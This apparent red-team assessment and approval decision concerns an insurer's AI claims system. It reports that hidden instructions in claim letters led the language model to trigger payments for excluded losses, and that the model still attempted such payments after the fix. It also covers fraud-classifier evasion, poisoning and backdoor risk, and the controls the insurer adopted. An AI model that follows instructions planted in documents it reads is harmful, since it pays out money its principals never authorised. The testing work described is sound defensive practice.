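The first finding was a leak between customers. In all 40 attempts, one of two test accounts received an answer prepared for the other, because the cache stored answers by question alone. The developers now store each answer by customer as well. The leak did not appear in 40 further attempts, and a reviewer confirmed that all three functions that use the cache follow the new rule. The review matters more than the retest, because the testers could have missed a function that runs rarely.

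The second was an unsafe model format, because the insurer stored the fraud classifier as a pickle file. The developers converted the file to safetensors and changed the loader to refuse pickle files, and it refused all five that the testers gave it. The conversion also changed the file's checksum, which could have left it unclear whether the evasion test results applied to the new file. So the developers ran the old and new files on 10,000 past claims and got identical scores. The approval record lists both checksums.

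The third finding mattered most for the decision. Hidden instructions triggered a payment for an excluded loss in 18 of 300 trials, or 6% (95% Wilson interval 3.8% to 9.3%). The testers used 12 techniques with 25 letters each, and all 18 successes came from three of the techniques. The interval treats the letters as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

The payment function had checked only the €200 limit and let the model supply the type of loss. Now it takes the customer and the type of loss from the claim form and checks them against the policy. If the policy does not cover the loss, the claim goes to a claims handler. The testers repeated the test with 300 letters, 150 new and 150 from the first test, including all 18 that had worked. None triggered a payment for an excluded loss, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate.

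That bound could mislead an approver who took it to describe the model. In 16 of the 300 retest trials, the model still tried to make the payment and the function refused. The model had hardly improved, so the outcome is "behavioural susceptibility", not "no observed penetration". Sixteen refusals are also weak evidence that the function works, because on their own they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. The testers therefore replaced the model with a small program that sent 2,000 hostile requests straight to the function. The function refused them all, and a reviewer found no way around the check.

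Of 200 ordinary claims for covered losses, the system paid 83 automatically before the restriction and 79 afterwards. The four no longer paid automatically went to a claims handler because customers had chosen the wrong type of loss on the form, and the insurer accepts this reduction in automatic payments.

In the evasion test, 14 of 200 false claims got past the fraud classifier within ten attempts each. The insurer had agreed beforehand to accept up to 20.

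#### The decision

The head of risk approves the system with conditions, from 1 March to 31 August 2027.

1. The fraud classifier stays on the recorded weights. Monthly retraining remains suspended until testers have examined poisoning and the approver has accepted the result.
2. Automatic payments may not exceed €200 each or €1,000 a day in total. The payment function enforces both limits, and only the approver may raise them.
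3. A claims handler reviews every claim above €2,000, even if the classifier passes it.
4. If the supplier changes the language model, automatic payments stop until the testers have repeated the 300-letter test.
5. A named engineer reviews all refused payments and a sample of completed ones every week. Two payments for excluded losses within a month end the approval for automatic payments.

The approver also signs a list of accepted risks. The language model still follows some hidden instructions, and a letter may be able to raise the payment for a covered loss within the €200 limit. Either model may contain a backdoor. Suspending retraining keeps new poisoned data out of the classifier but does not address claims that fraudsters planted before January, so the third condition is necessary.

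The daily limit lets the approver quantify part of this risk. If every automatic payment for 184 days were fraudulent and nobody noticed, the insurer would lose €184,000. With the weekly review, the insurer should notice after losing about €7,000. Both amounts depend on the code that enforces the limit, but not on the language model's behaviour.

The approval lasts six months rather than a year because the first condition stops the classifier from learning from recent claims, so it will miss new kinds of fraud. The insurer expects this to show by the autumn. By then, the insurer must either build the retraining environment and have the poisoning test done, or ask the approver to accept an ageing classifier for longer.
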